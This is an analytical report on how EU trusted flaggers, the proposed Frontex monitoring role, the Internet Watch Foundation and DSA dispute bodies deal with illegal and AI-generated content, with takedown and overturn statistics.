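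Late or missing replies are better evidence of a platform's failure than a low takedown rate. A platform may have good reasons to reject a notice, but Article 22 requires it to decide promptly either way. ÖIAT received no response to 6% of its notices, and on Facebook almost a fifth took between one and four weeks. A flagger can complain to a regulator or go to court. vzbv has filed a complaint about Google with the German coordinator and has begun passing cases to its legal enforcement team. Google did not answer heise online's questions about the flagger system.

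Greece Fact Check reports that Meta left content up when ordinary users reported it, and removed the same or similar content only after a trusted flagger's report. This gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the flagger. In its example, however, a user had reported an ad as pornographic, while the flagger also pointed out that it promoted an unlicensed medical product. Meta may have responded to the better argument rather than the flagger's status. That would still be a benefit of using experts, but a user who made the same argument might have got the same result.

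### Deepfakes in the annual reports

AI-generated content appears throughout these annual reports, but they do not give separate figures for it. According to Greece Fact Check, deepfakes and other manipulated videos of politicians, bankers and celebrities played "a dominant role" in the financial scams it reported, and scammers often used deepfakes of Greek doctors to sell medical products. It also found that scammers used AI to produce many versions of the same ad so that some would get past Meta's software. It does not give the number of deepfakes it reported or the share that Meta removed.

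Debunk.org describes ads for Chicken Road, a gambling game without an EU licence, that included a deepfake of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Its 381 reports on illegal gambling games led Meta to remove 6,312 pages. But these ads also used fake news segments, fake payment notices and doctored app screens, so the total doesn't show how many deepfakes were involved. A large part of ÖIAT's 75 notices to TikTok concerned AI-generated war videos, content glorifying violence and terrorism, and Nazi propaganda. TikTok left most of the reported items up, but ÖIAT does not say how many of those were AI-generated.

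The reason lies partly in the reporting rules. Flaggers must break their notices down by hosting service, type of illegal content and action taken, according to Tech Policy Press' *Building Trust in the Digital Service Act's Trusted Flaggers*. "AI-generated" is not a type of illegal content, so a deepfake investment ad counts as fraud, just like an ad a person wrote. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to remove it.

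It does matter for judging whether platforms are worse at handling AI-generated content than other illegal material. The takedown rates for scam ads probably apply reasonably well to deepfake ads, since those made up much of what Greece Fact Check reported. The rates are a poor guide to fake nudes or AI-made war videos, where legality is harder to judge or the platform's response has been weaker.

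Flaggers could fill the gap by recording whether each item appears to be AI-generated. That would add to their unpaid work, and they would miss some convincing fakes. Debunk.org identified deepfakes from visual flaws, comparisons with genuine footage and patterns that its software recognised. The free detectors that companies must offer flaggers under the EU's code of practice could help with files that still carry a mark. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) already includes advice on what flaggers' reports should contain, and the final version was still pending in mid-November 2026. On 4 December the Commission invited evidence for its evaluation of the DSA, including on how platforms handle notices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

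## Frontex, HateAid and the independence of trusted flaggers

In November 2026, none of the 90 trusted flaggers was an EU agency or a law enforcement body, according to Jahangir. On 27 October, the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public social media posts and seek trusted flagger status. Article 22 requires trusted flaggers to be independent only from platforms, not from governments, clients or funders, so it offers little help in judging whether a flagger like Frontex would be independent enough.

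### The Frontex proposal

Frontex would run a new Online Monitoring and Response Centre, which the Commission says is needed to counter smuggling networks that organise border crossings on social media. In July 2026 thousands of migrants crossed into Ceuta, a Spanish exclave in North Africa, within a few hours. Social media played a central role, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts* (2026).

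Besides sending notices, Frontex could ask national authorities to order a platform to remove content (Article 9 of the DSA) or to hand over information about a user (Article 10), but it could not issue either order itself. The new law would not automatically make Frontex a trusted flagger. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that Frontex would have to apply and that she expected regulators to approve it for its "special expertise". Frontex has its headquarters in Warsaw, so the decision would presumably fall to the Polish coordinator. The European Parliament and the Council must first agree on the law, according to the Commission's press release, reprinted by Europalov (2026), a Norwegian site on EU law.

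The centre would look for posts about people smuggling, unauthorised crossings, cross-border crime and violence at borders. It would also look for disinformation, much of which is lawful. Suppose an AI-generated video shows a crowd walking through an open gate in Ceuta's border fence. If a smuggler uses it to sell places on a boat, the ad is illegal and Frontex could flag it. If someone posts the same video to argue that Europe has lost control of its borders, the post is still false but probably legal, in which case Frontex could monitor it but would have no grounds to send a notice.

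Some of this content would also concern Frontex itself. The agency would have a stake in whether a video of border guards beating migrants is genuine or a deepfake. In *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, Gullo (2026) argues that Frontex has already failed to protect people from serious human rights abuses.

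Members of the European Parliament from both left and right have criticised the plan. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, accepts that platforms should remove smugglers' ads but objects to a much broader mandate to watch online speech. Frontex issued a tender for similar monitoring powers in 2019 but withdrew it after criticism over privacy.

### When a request feels like an order

EFF and 27 other rights organisations asked the Commission in November 2026 to withdraw the proposed powers. They accept that a trusted flagger's notice is a request that a platform may refuse. But a platform that received one from Frontex would know that the same agency could ask a national authority for an order to remove the post or identify its author. Refusing could lead to a legal dispute, while the platform would lose almost nothing by removing one post. The groups conclude that platforms would treat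 the notices as "proxy takedown orders" and that lawful posts would disappear without any authority having ruled on them.

The Commission says its proposal respects the difference between a notice and an order. In law it does, because platforms would still judge each notice and national authorities would still decide whether to issue an order. If a platform removed a post, the user could also complain to the platform and then go to a dispute settlement body.

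The disagreement is therefore about how platforms would behave. Existing flaggers' results give the Commission some support. Platforms left up about half or more of what the consumer organisations vzbv and ÖIAT flagged in 2025, so they don't treat every notice as a command. But neither organisation has anything like Frontex's proposed role in requesting orders, so their results can't refute the groups' prediction about a kind of flagger that doesn't exist yet.

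### What paragraph 31 rules out

The Commission's draft guidelines on trusted flaggers, published in May 2026, address a similar problem. Paragraph 31 recommends that national authorities with the power to issue orders against illegal content "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". A department of such an authority may still qualify if it has enough autonomy and no power to issue orders. Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe told Jahangir that the Frontex proposal "goes against the Commission's own draft guidelines".

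On a literal reading, it doesn't. Frontex is an EU agency rather than a national authority and could only ask for orders. Other flaggers can also ask the authorities for help, as vzbv did when it complained to the German coordinator about Google.

The reasons behind paragraph 31 count against the proposal, though. In one of the draft's examples, a coordinator rightly refuses flagger status to a market surveillance authority that can order removals, because platforms could not tell in which capacity it was writing. A platform might likewise be unsure whether a notice from Frontex was an ordinary one or a warning that an order would follow. In another example, a platform wrongly treats notices from an autonomous department as orders, which the department has no power to issue. The Commission presents this as poor practice by the platform, but the example also shows that the Commission takes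 seriously the most speculative step in the groups' argument, that a platform may obey a sender who cannot give it orders.

Others want a stricter rule. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, wants coordinators to exclude law enforcement bodies altogether, because a police unit with no power to issue orders may still be investigating the person whose post it flags. EFF and ARTICLE 19 say in their *Joint submission* (2026) that coordinators should generally refuse such bodies. Even eco, the internet industry association, doubts that platforms could keep notices and orders separate in practice when both come from the same authority.

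The Commission could avoid much of the problem by giving Frontex only one of the two roles. Notices work well for smugglers' ads, which are numerous and often plainly illegal. Orders are better for disputed posts, because Article 9 requires the issuing authority to state the legal basis, explain why the content is illegal and say how to challenge the decision.

Paragraph 31 is not yet final, and the guidelines will not be binding even after they are adopted. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation* (2026) set a target of adopting them in the second half of 2026, but the Commission had announced no final version by early December. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national coordinators, did not mention the guidelines in the summary of its 19 November meeting.

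### Clients, funders and owners

Some trusted flaggers already represent private interests. The European Commission's list includes the anti-piracy firms Piracymeter in Lithuania and Axghouse in Estonia; BREIN, a Dutch foundation that enforces copyright for the entertainment industry; and Barzanò & Zanardo, an Italian intellectual property firm. It also includes CropLife Lietuva, an association of pesticide makers, which may flag illegal products.

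These organisations know their subjects well, and a film studio's interest in removing a pirated film coincides with the law. That interest and the law diverge when legality is uncertain. If a user posts an AI-generated parody of a film, the studio may want it removed, but EU copyright law protects parody. An anti-piracy firm working for the studio would have a commercial reason to flag the video and little reason to check whether the parody exception applies.

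Article 22 has no specific rule against this. Its only safeguard is the general requirement that flaggers work "diligently, accurately and objectively". According to *Private companies can become 'trusted flaggers,' EU digital law draft guidance says* (Brandstätter, 2026), the draft guidelines say that private companies and rights holders can qualify, but advise coordinators to examine commercial applicants more closely. A coordinator could, for example, expect such a firm's notices to be more accurate than those of other flaggers in the same field.

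eco objects to treating commercial interests as a problem in themselves. It argues that a firm that reports phishing sites for a bank has good reason to be accurate, because false reports would annoy the client, damage its standing with platforms and put its certificate at risk. That is convincing for phishing, where a mistake could take down the bank's own website or a customer's. It is less convincing for copyright, where the person harmed by a false report is usually a stranger to the client. The threat to the certificate also works only if platforms notice the errors and report them. eco does support one useful safeguard, which is to have flaggers disclose whose interests they represent, possibly in the public list itself.

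Trusted flaggers must be independent from platforms, but under the draft, platform funding does not automatically disqualify an applicant. In its response, *Trusted Flagger Guidelines* (2026), the German digital industry association BVDW welcomes this and says the test should be whether the money could impair the applicant's judgement. eco notes that child protection hotlines have worked with platforms for decades, and that excluding them would remove some of the most experienced flaggers. Sekwenz and colleagues found that the role comes with no funding of its own, so a strict ban on platform funding could also leave only organisations with paying members or clients.

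Coordinators can apply that test only if they know how a flagger is funded. Euroconsumers wants requests for more information about funding to remain limited to exceptional cases with concrete signs of a problem. That would spare small organisations some paperwork, but a coordinator that never sees the funding arrangements is unlikely to find such signs. Publishing the main sources of funding once a year would be a modest burden by comparison.

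The draft requires even less on independence from governments. Coordinators should check that applicants are free from political influence, but GNI complains that the text does not explain how to do this. Flaggers would have to publish the procedures that keep them independent of platforms, but not those that keep them independent of governments. GNI also wants government-affiliated flaggers to reapply every two years, because a change of government or funding can undermine a body that was independent when it applied. GNI describes flagger status as indefinite, but Ireland's central bank has a certificate for only three years, so coordinators can already set a limit.

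### HateAid, REspect! and the charge of censorship

Governments can also put pressure on flaggers from outside. In December 2025 the US State Department announced entry bans on five Europeans. Two of them, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, lead HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. HateAid had become a trusted flagger that June for illegal speech and cyber violence, including violence against women. The others were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index.

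Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, accused the five of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American views. HateAid's leaders called the bans an act of repression by a government trying to silence its critics and said they would not be intimidated.

The American complaint belongs to a wider argument about "censorship-by-proxy", a phrase that ADF International, a conservative Christian legal organisation, used when criticising the DSA (Brussels Signal, 2025). According to this argument, a government can suppress speech without openly banning it by certifying private organisations to complain, making platforms hear their complaints first, and threatening platforms with fines if they handle illegal content badly. Posts then disappear without an official order, and the author has no obvious government decision to challenge. The European Conservative's *Rethink the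 Digital Services Act, Over 100 Experts Tell Brussels* describes an open letter that makes this charge against trusted flaggers and says they operate without transparency.

The letter also objects to the DSA's definition of illegal content, which covers anything that breaks EU law or the law of any member state. It argues that the strictest national law could set the standard for the whole EU, and even for users outside it. ADF International cites rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that allow removals to apply beyond national borders, and a letter in which the US House Judiciary Committee warned Virkkunen that the DSA could curb speech protected by the US Constitution.

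This criticism is partly right. A platform that finds that a flagged item breaks its own rules may delete it everywhere, even if an American posted it legally at home. But the platform is then enforcing rules it wrote. According to ÖIAT, an item that breaks only national law disappears only in that country, so the strictest standard does not spread to other countries. The charge of secrecy is also too broad, since flaggers must publish annual reports. The draft guidelines would add details of individual notices, including the law invoked and whether the platform disputed it.

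The rights groups that oppose the Frontex plan share the fear of indirect censorship, but they want to keep the DSA's safeguards and stop state bodies from getting around them. EFF and ARTICLE 19 consider non-governmental flaggers important and ask for them to be protected against abusive campaigns that could undermine their independence.

REspect!, a reporting centre run by a youth foundation in Baden-Württemberg, became Germany's first trusted flagger in October 2024. It then faced hatred, ridicule and defamation, according to heise online, and critics called the trusted flagger system an "opinion police". Such pressure could discourage other organisations from applying for the role, which is already unpaid. Both REspect! and HateAid have received German federal funding, so it is fair to ask how independent they are of the government, but public funding alone doesn't prove that either organisation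 flags lawful opinions.

### No documented case of capture so far

There appears to be no documented case of a captured trusted flagger causing platforms to remove lawful posts. GNI argues from the structure of the system and cites no wrongful removal. EFF and ARTICLE 19 refer to "risk and evidence" that platforms may check trusted flaggers' notices less thoroughly, but they don't identify a case either. The arguments about Frontex, anti-piracy firms and HateAid all concern what a flagger's incentives might lead it to do, and none includes separate evidence on AI-generated content.

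The absence of cases is only mildly reassuring, because such a removal would be hard to detect with an unreliable public database and no routine independent checks on notices. GNI suggests that platforms tell users when the flagger was a government body, and publish separate rejection rates for government and other flaggers. If platforms almost never rejected notices from public bodies but often rejected similar ones from charities, that would be the first real evidence of undue deference. The comparison would have to cover the same kind of content, since a central bank that reports obvious scams should have few rejections anyway.

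## The Internet Watch Foundation and AI-generated child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and gets companies to remove or block them. Internet companies set it up in 1996, and its members, which include Google and Meta, still provide much of its funding. It does a trusted flagger's job outside the DSA, but companies defer to it more than to most flaggers. Many automatically block whatever it lists.

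### From a report to a block list

The IWF receives reports from the public, companies and police, and its analysts also search for material themselves, according to *IWF Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the British police education programme CEOP Education. In 2025 the analysts assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained or led to child sexual abuse material (IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*). They did not confirm the other 31%, so companies that blocked everything reported would block a good deal by mistake.

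An analyst decides whether each image breaks UK law, which covers AI-generated images too. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that the law treats an image as a photograph if nobody could tell it from one. Cartoons, drawings and obviously computer-made pictures fall under a separate law, and the IWF keeps a separate list of them.

The IWF then asks the company hosting the image to take it down, usually through a partner hotline if the host is abroad. Some hosts are slow or don't respond, so the IWF also gives its members a list of web page addresses, which internet providers can block while the image is still online, and a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the images.

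A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. The simplest kind changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which are based on the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture, so that a resized or compressed copy gets almost the same code. When a user uploads a picture, the platform calculates its hash and compares it with those on the IWF's list. If it is close enough to one of them, the platform blocks the upload, and it never needs a copy of the original image to do this. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025, and it offers small firms a matching tool called *Image Intercept*.

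### Why newly generated images get through

A hash list works well for photographs because the same ones circulate for years, so one analyst's decision can stop thousands of copies. An image generator makes a different picture each time, so the hash of a new picture is not yet on any list.

The hash list helps platforms block AI-generated images that people share repeatedly, but it can't stop anyone from sharing a new image for the first time. If someone generates 1,000 illegal images and posts them, the list catches none of them. If analysts then find 50, platforms can block later copies of those 50 but not the other 950, and the same person can make another 1,000 the next day.

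British border officers can scan a phone in about 15 seconds for images in a national police database, but the scan misses anything the police have not yet catalogued, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

To find new images, platforms need software that estimates from the picture itself whether it shows abuse. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, will require large platforms to use such software on content that users share publicly. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Ofcom is also extending hash matching to more sites, including pornography services (IWF, *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*).

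When a platform uses a hash list, an outside analyst has already judged the image and the platform only looks for copies. Detection software shifts the first decision to the company, which chooses the tool and decides how certain it must be before it acts. This is self-policing again. The IWF can still assess the images the software finds, but not the ones it misses.

### Reports rose 154%, images and videos 14%

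The IWF's figures for AI-generated material depend heavily on what it counts. A report may concern a web page with one image or with hundreds. The Japan Times, for example, reported that 210 web pages with AI-generated material in the first half of 2025 contained 1,286 videos. The yearly figures below come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and its page on still images. The 2024 totals of about 7,000 are the IWF's two-year total of 15,036 minus the 2025 figures.

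| Realistic AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Up more than 260-fold |
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | Down by about a third |

The problem appears to have more than doubled in 2025 if measured by reports, but could appear to have shrunk if measured by still images. The biggest change was the move to video. The IWF says new open-source video models may have contributed to this move, and its analysts have seen people switch from making images to making videos.

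Still images then increased again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. (That comparison uses a 2025 total of 4,512, slightly lower than the one in the table.) The increase looks smaller next to 2024, when the full-year total was about 7,000, though 2026 will probably end well above that too.

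None of these figures measures prevalence, meaning how much of this material exists or how many people see it. The IWF says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites an IWF study that found 3,512 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month. That is about three-quarters of the still images the IWF counted in all of 2025. If analysts studied such a forum one year and not the next, the total could fall sharply even if offenders were making more. To measure prevalence, the IWF would have to check a random sample of the same services in the same way every year.

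AI-generated pictures made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, but this could be an underestimate. Analysts used to recognise many of them by their overly polished look. They now also see grainy, badly lit ones that resemble ordinary photographs. If an analyst mistakes one for a photograph, the IWF undercounts AI-generated images but still blocks the picture, because the law treats AI-generated images and photographs alike.

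Reports from children are useful separate evidence because they don't depend on where analysts search. Under-18s in the UK can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026 the service received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. By the end of June the IWF had confirmed illegal material and acted in 268 cases of suspected fakes, according to ESCB, a local child safeguarding board. More children may also have heard of the service, since total reports to it rose by 66% in 2025. These figures make it likely that the problem is growing, but they don't show how fast.

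### When the test is itself a crime

It would be better to stop image generators from producing this material at all, and outsiders could help by testing them. The obvious test is to ask a generator for illegal images and check whether its safeguards block the request. But if the safeguards fail, the tester has created an illegal image in the course of finding a dangerous fault.

British law allows IWF analysts to view illegal material under an exception for preventing and investigating crime. But the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies testing their models in this way were either breaking the law or taking a significant legal risk. According to AISI, most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods" instead.

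Since 29 June 2026, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* have allowed the government to create a legal defence for authorised testers. It can cover tests for child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. A tester is protected only after the government has written detailed regulations, both Houses of Parliament have approved them, and a minister has authorised that tester. Until then, anyone who tests a generator for this material still risks prosecution.

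Ministers say they could authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers (UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). AISI expects them to choose only a few. The regulations can set conditions for testers, impose fines for breaking them and let ministers suspend or withdraw an authorisation. AISI is helping the Home Office design the detailed safeguards, which should prevent images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. In the House of Lords, the minister David Hanson promised "rigorous oversight" of the testing (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)).

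Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on the choice of testers. A minister could therefore authorise only AI developers, which would let companies legally check themselves but add no independent check. Even an authorised charity may struggle to test a model before its release, because it needs the company to give it access. The defence removes a good excuse for not testing, but the IWF notes that no law requires companies to test their models for this risk before release or to share the results.

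Testing before release also cannot fully prevent misuse, according to AISI. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and train it further on illegal images, so a model that passed every test could still become dangerous. The Act therefore also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool designed to create such images, punishable by up to five years in prison, though this offence did not come into force when the Act was passed. AISI and Thorn, a child safety organisation, have also published a voluntary protocol for developers and for the websites that host models.

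### Who checks the IWF

An organisation that depends on technology companies for money has a reason to treat them leniently. The IWF could search members' services less thoroughly, for example, or avoid criticising them in public. The conflict of interest would be greater if it tested image generators, a role it has welcomed (IWF (2025)), because Google and Meta both make them, and a bad result could embarrass a company that helps fund it.

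The law limits this conflict by setting a standard for what goes on the lists that members can't vote to change. Members also gain little from leaving an abuse image online, since it earns them almost nothing and could expose them to prosecution. Meta's scam ads, by contrast, brought in billions of dollars. Members' interests are more likely to differ from the IWF's on expensive new duties, but the IWF still wants governments to require companies to make their AI products safe by design.

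Members also lose very little when the IWF blocks something it shouldn't. Such mistakes harm website owners and readers, who need a way to appeal. In December 2008 the IWF added the Wikipedia article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions, to its list of blocked addresses. The article showed the original cover, a photograph of a naked girl, which an analyst had judged potentially illegal. Most large British internet providers then blocked the article, including its text, and some showed readers a "page not found" error instead of explaining why.

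The block also unintentionally stopped many people in Britain from editing any Wikipedia article anonymously for a time. Providers sent their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few filtering computers, so huge numbers of people seemed to share the same few internet addresses. Wikipedia uses internet addresses to identify vandals who edit without an account, and it could no longer tell such users apart.

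The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, protested. The IWF first confirmed its assessment, but its board reversed the decision four days after the block began. The board still considered the picture potentially illegal, but took into account its context, age and wide availability.

The IWF deserves credit for the quick correction, but Wikipedia's case was unusually easy to notice because the site had thousands of active editors and an organisation that could get worldwide press coverage. The owner of a small website might never find out why British visitors had disappeared. Outsiders also cannot routinely check the list for mistakes, because publishing it would give offenders a directory of illegal material.

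Inspections are therefore particularly important. In a human rights audit published in 2014, Ken Macdonald, a former head of public prosecutions in England and Wales, recommended that a retired judge lead an inspection of the hotline at least every two years and make the final decision on appeals. A judge can examine the secret list without publishing it and has no reason to protect the analysts' reputation. Inspectors would be most useful if they checked a random sample of decisions and published the error rate, since appeals reveal only mistakes that someone has noticed. Such checks matter for AI-generated images too, because a wrong entry on the hash list can lead many platforms to remove a lawful picture at once.

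### What other AI-generated content lacks

The IWF can work this way because sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and usually in any context. There are exceptions, especially for AI-generated images, which the IWF says are not illegal in every EU state, though a proposed directive would change that. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes a similar divide between American and British law. A company that uses the IWF's list worldwide may therefore block some images that are legal where the user lives. Few people would object to that, but many would object if a platform applied one country's rules on political speech worldwide.

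A trained analyst can also usually judge these images just by looking at them, which is much harder with other AI-generated content. A fake nude of an adult may be legal or illegal depending on whether the person consented, as with the sexualised images people made with the chatbot Grok. A deepfake video of a politician may be satire in one post and fraud in another. If a platform put the video's hash on a block list, it would also block news reports and fact-checks that showed the video.

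Hash lists can still work for adults' intimate images if the people in them come forward, because they can say whether they consented. The Crime and Policing Act now provides for registering such images. The word of the person depicted can't settle the matter for a political deepfake, because a politician can say that it is fake but should not get to decide whether the public may see it.

The IWF also has strong legal backing. Its analysts are legally allowed to handle the material, and a host that knowingly keeps it online risks prosecution. The law is less clear about chatbot answers. In the Lords debate, the Liberal Democrat Baroness Doocey cited the view of Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, that chatbots do not trigger the duties on illegal content because the law does not consider them capable of intent. On that view, words that would be illegal if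 a person wrote them could be legal if a chatbot produced them, and an outside analyst who found them would have no clear legal basis for demanding their removal.

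## Appeals Centre Europe, User Rights and out-of-court disputes

Most people whose posts a platform wrongly removes can't get worldwide press coverage as Wikipedia could, and going to court over one post costs far more than the post is worth. Article 21 of the DSA gives users in the EU a cheaper way to have the platform's decision reviewed, through a certified dispute body. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that coordinators in eight member states had certified nine of these bodies by June 2026. Two of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin and User Rights in Berlin, have each received thousands of disputes. Nearly all the evidence from these two bodies concerns content moderation in general, but one documented case involves an AI-generated video.

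### From complaint to decision

Suppose TikTok removes an AI-generated video that makes fun of a minister, and the woman who posted it thinks the moderators mistook satire for deception. Under the DSA, she can complain to TikTok first or go straight to an out-of-court dispute body or a court, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 21 Out of Court Dispute Settlement Guidance and Application Form* (2024). She may pick any certified body in the EU that covers TikTok and works in a language she knows. Someone who reported the video would have the same right if TikTok left it up.

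A user whose content was removed has six months to submit a short online form to the Appeals Centre. Staff then check whether the case is eligible. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The others fell outside its scope or came with too little information. User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible, about half of them because the dispute did not fall under Article 21.

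The Appeals Centre judges only whether a platform followed its own rules, while User Rights also rules on whether content is illegal. The narrower test still covers most moderation decisions. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

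Next, the Appeals Centre asks TikTok for the video, which it needs for the review. If TikTok doesn't send the video within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may issue a default decision, ruling for the user without judging the content. If the disputed post is still online, reviewers can open the user's link instead.

If the video arrives, a reviewer compares it with TikTok's rules and their exceptions, and either upholds or overturns the removal. A dispute body has 90 days to decide, or 180 if the case is highly complex. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) had given a much lower average of 19 days for disputes received in August 2025, but its data ended on 31 August, so that average could include only disputes settled within the month.

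TikTok must engage with the process in good faith, but it can reject the decision. The user isn't bound by it either and can still sue. TikTok may refuse to take part if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, which reproduces the article.

### 59% or 88%

The Appeals Centre made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. It upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases and overturned it in 1,714 after reviewing the content. The other 7,378 were default decisions. The overturn rate was 59% excluding defaults, or about 88% if defaults count as overturned.

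The 88% mainly reflects how often platforms failed to supply the content. If the platforms had been right in every default case, the Appeals Centre would have had reason to overturn only 17% of the decisions. The true share lies between 17% and 88% and depends heavily on suspended accounts, which make up most of the defaults. The table's figure for suspension defaults is the total number of defaults minus those for the other two types.

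| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform left up content the user had reported | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

If the unreviewed cases of each type had turned out like the reviewed ones, the Appeals Centre would have overturned about 47% of all the decisions. This estimate is rough because the few suspension cases in which platforms sent content may not be typical. Still, 59% is probably too high for the whole caseload, because the reviewed cases include so few suspensions.

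Users decide what to contest, so these percentages do not measure the platforms' error rates. More than 1,000 of the 2,907 reviewed disputes came from three organisations that collect examples of hate speech to show where moderation fails. They looked for posts that broke the rules, and the Appeals Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. Almost half of all reviewed disputes concerned posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. The 59% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well platforms judge nudity or AI-generated videos.

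Platforms reverse a smaller share of their moderation decisions on internal review than the Appeals Centre does. Over two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through internal complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. However, the Commission describes these reversals as decisions affecting users' own content or accounts, whereas about three-quarters of the disputes that the Appeals Centre reviewed came from people who wanted someone else's post removed. For removed content alone, the reversal rates are 30% for the platforms and 52% for the Appeals Centre. Part of that gap may be because only the most determined users go on to a dispute body.

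Self-policing corrects far more mistakes in absolute numbers than the Appeals Centre does. The platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, while the Appeals Centre overturned 1,714 in one year after reviewing the content. A dispute body is useful mainly when a platform won't admit a mistake.

HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) comes closer to measuring that benefit, because the organisation took the same posts through each stage. Between April 2024 and July 2025 it reported 301 items that its lawyers considered illegal. The platforms removed fewer than half after the first report. Of HateAid's internal complaints about the rest, 24% succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. It then took 50 cases to four dispute bodies, and platforms removed the content in 34% of them. HateAid could not always tell whether a platform had acted because of the dispute. It also says its sample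 isn't representative, and it campaigns for stricter enforcement. Even so, the platforms had already decided to keep these posts, so the 34% is better evidence of an outside body's effect than an overturn rate is.

### Why platforms don't send the content

Platforms give several reasons for withholding content, some better than others. YouTube, which had supplied no content by August 2025, cited privacy. In October 2025, a spokesperson told Courthouse News that the Appeals Centre lacked the safeguards YouTube needed to share users' data (*EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, 2025). YouTube wanted an agreement that complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

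Thomas Hughes, the Appeals Centre's chief executive, called this "disingenuous and misleading" when he spoke to Jahangir (2025) for *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. He said that YouTube had gone silent for long periods during almost a year of talks, while Meta, Pinterest and TikTok had signed data-sharing agreements in far less time. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said it would not be the first time large platforms had used data protection law as a shield or an excuse.

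The privacy concern is reasonable, because a disputed post can contain personal data about people who have no part in the dispute. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, points out in its *Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that the DSA doesn't specify how much information a platform must share to act in good faith. It wants dispute bodies to meet common security standards before they receive any information. But privacy law didn't make sharing impossible, since YouTube later signed an agreement with the Appeals Centre and began sending it content.

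The scope of users' right to a dispute is harder to settle. According to the Appeals Centre, YouTube still maintains that comments fall outside the DSA. HateAid found that YouTube offered an internal complaint procedure for reported videos but not for reported comments. YouTube's reading looks weak, because the right covers decisions about removing or restricting "information" that users provide, with no exception for comments. A deepfake video and the abusive comments below it can harm the person shown equally, but under YouTube's reading she could dispute only the decision about the video.

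Some platforms also argue that Article 21 doesn't cover users who repeatedly share content that may break the rules. The Appeals Centre rejects this, and the law expressly includes decisions to suspend accounts. But Hungary's dispute body has turned away people who lost their accounts after being hacked, because it could not identify a separate moderation decision to review.

The obstacle is often technical. When the Appeals Centre asks for the last post that led to a suspension, platforms reply that they can't find it. Sometimes they send the profile's short biography instead, which is of little use. Meta accounted for more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes but supplied the content in fewer than 100. It does give some users a reference number that leads straight to the disputed decision, which shows that the problem can be solved for individual posts.

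Default decisions prevent a platform from stopping a dispute by not replying. Hughes says the Appeals Centre issues them after 30 days so that users don't have to wait the full 90. But a default decision contains no explanation of what the platform did wrong and no reasoning that the user could take to court. In the roughly 1,100 cases about posts left online, it also favours the person who wants another user's post removed, although no reviewer has judged that post. If platforms carried out all of these decisions automatically, they would probably delete some posts that broke no rule.

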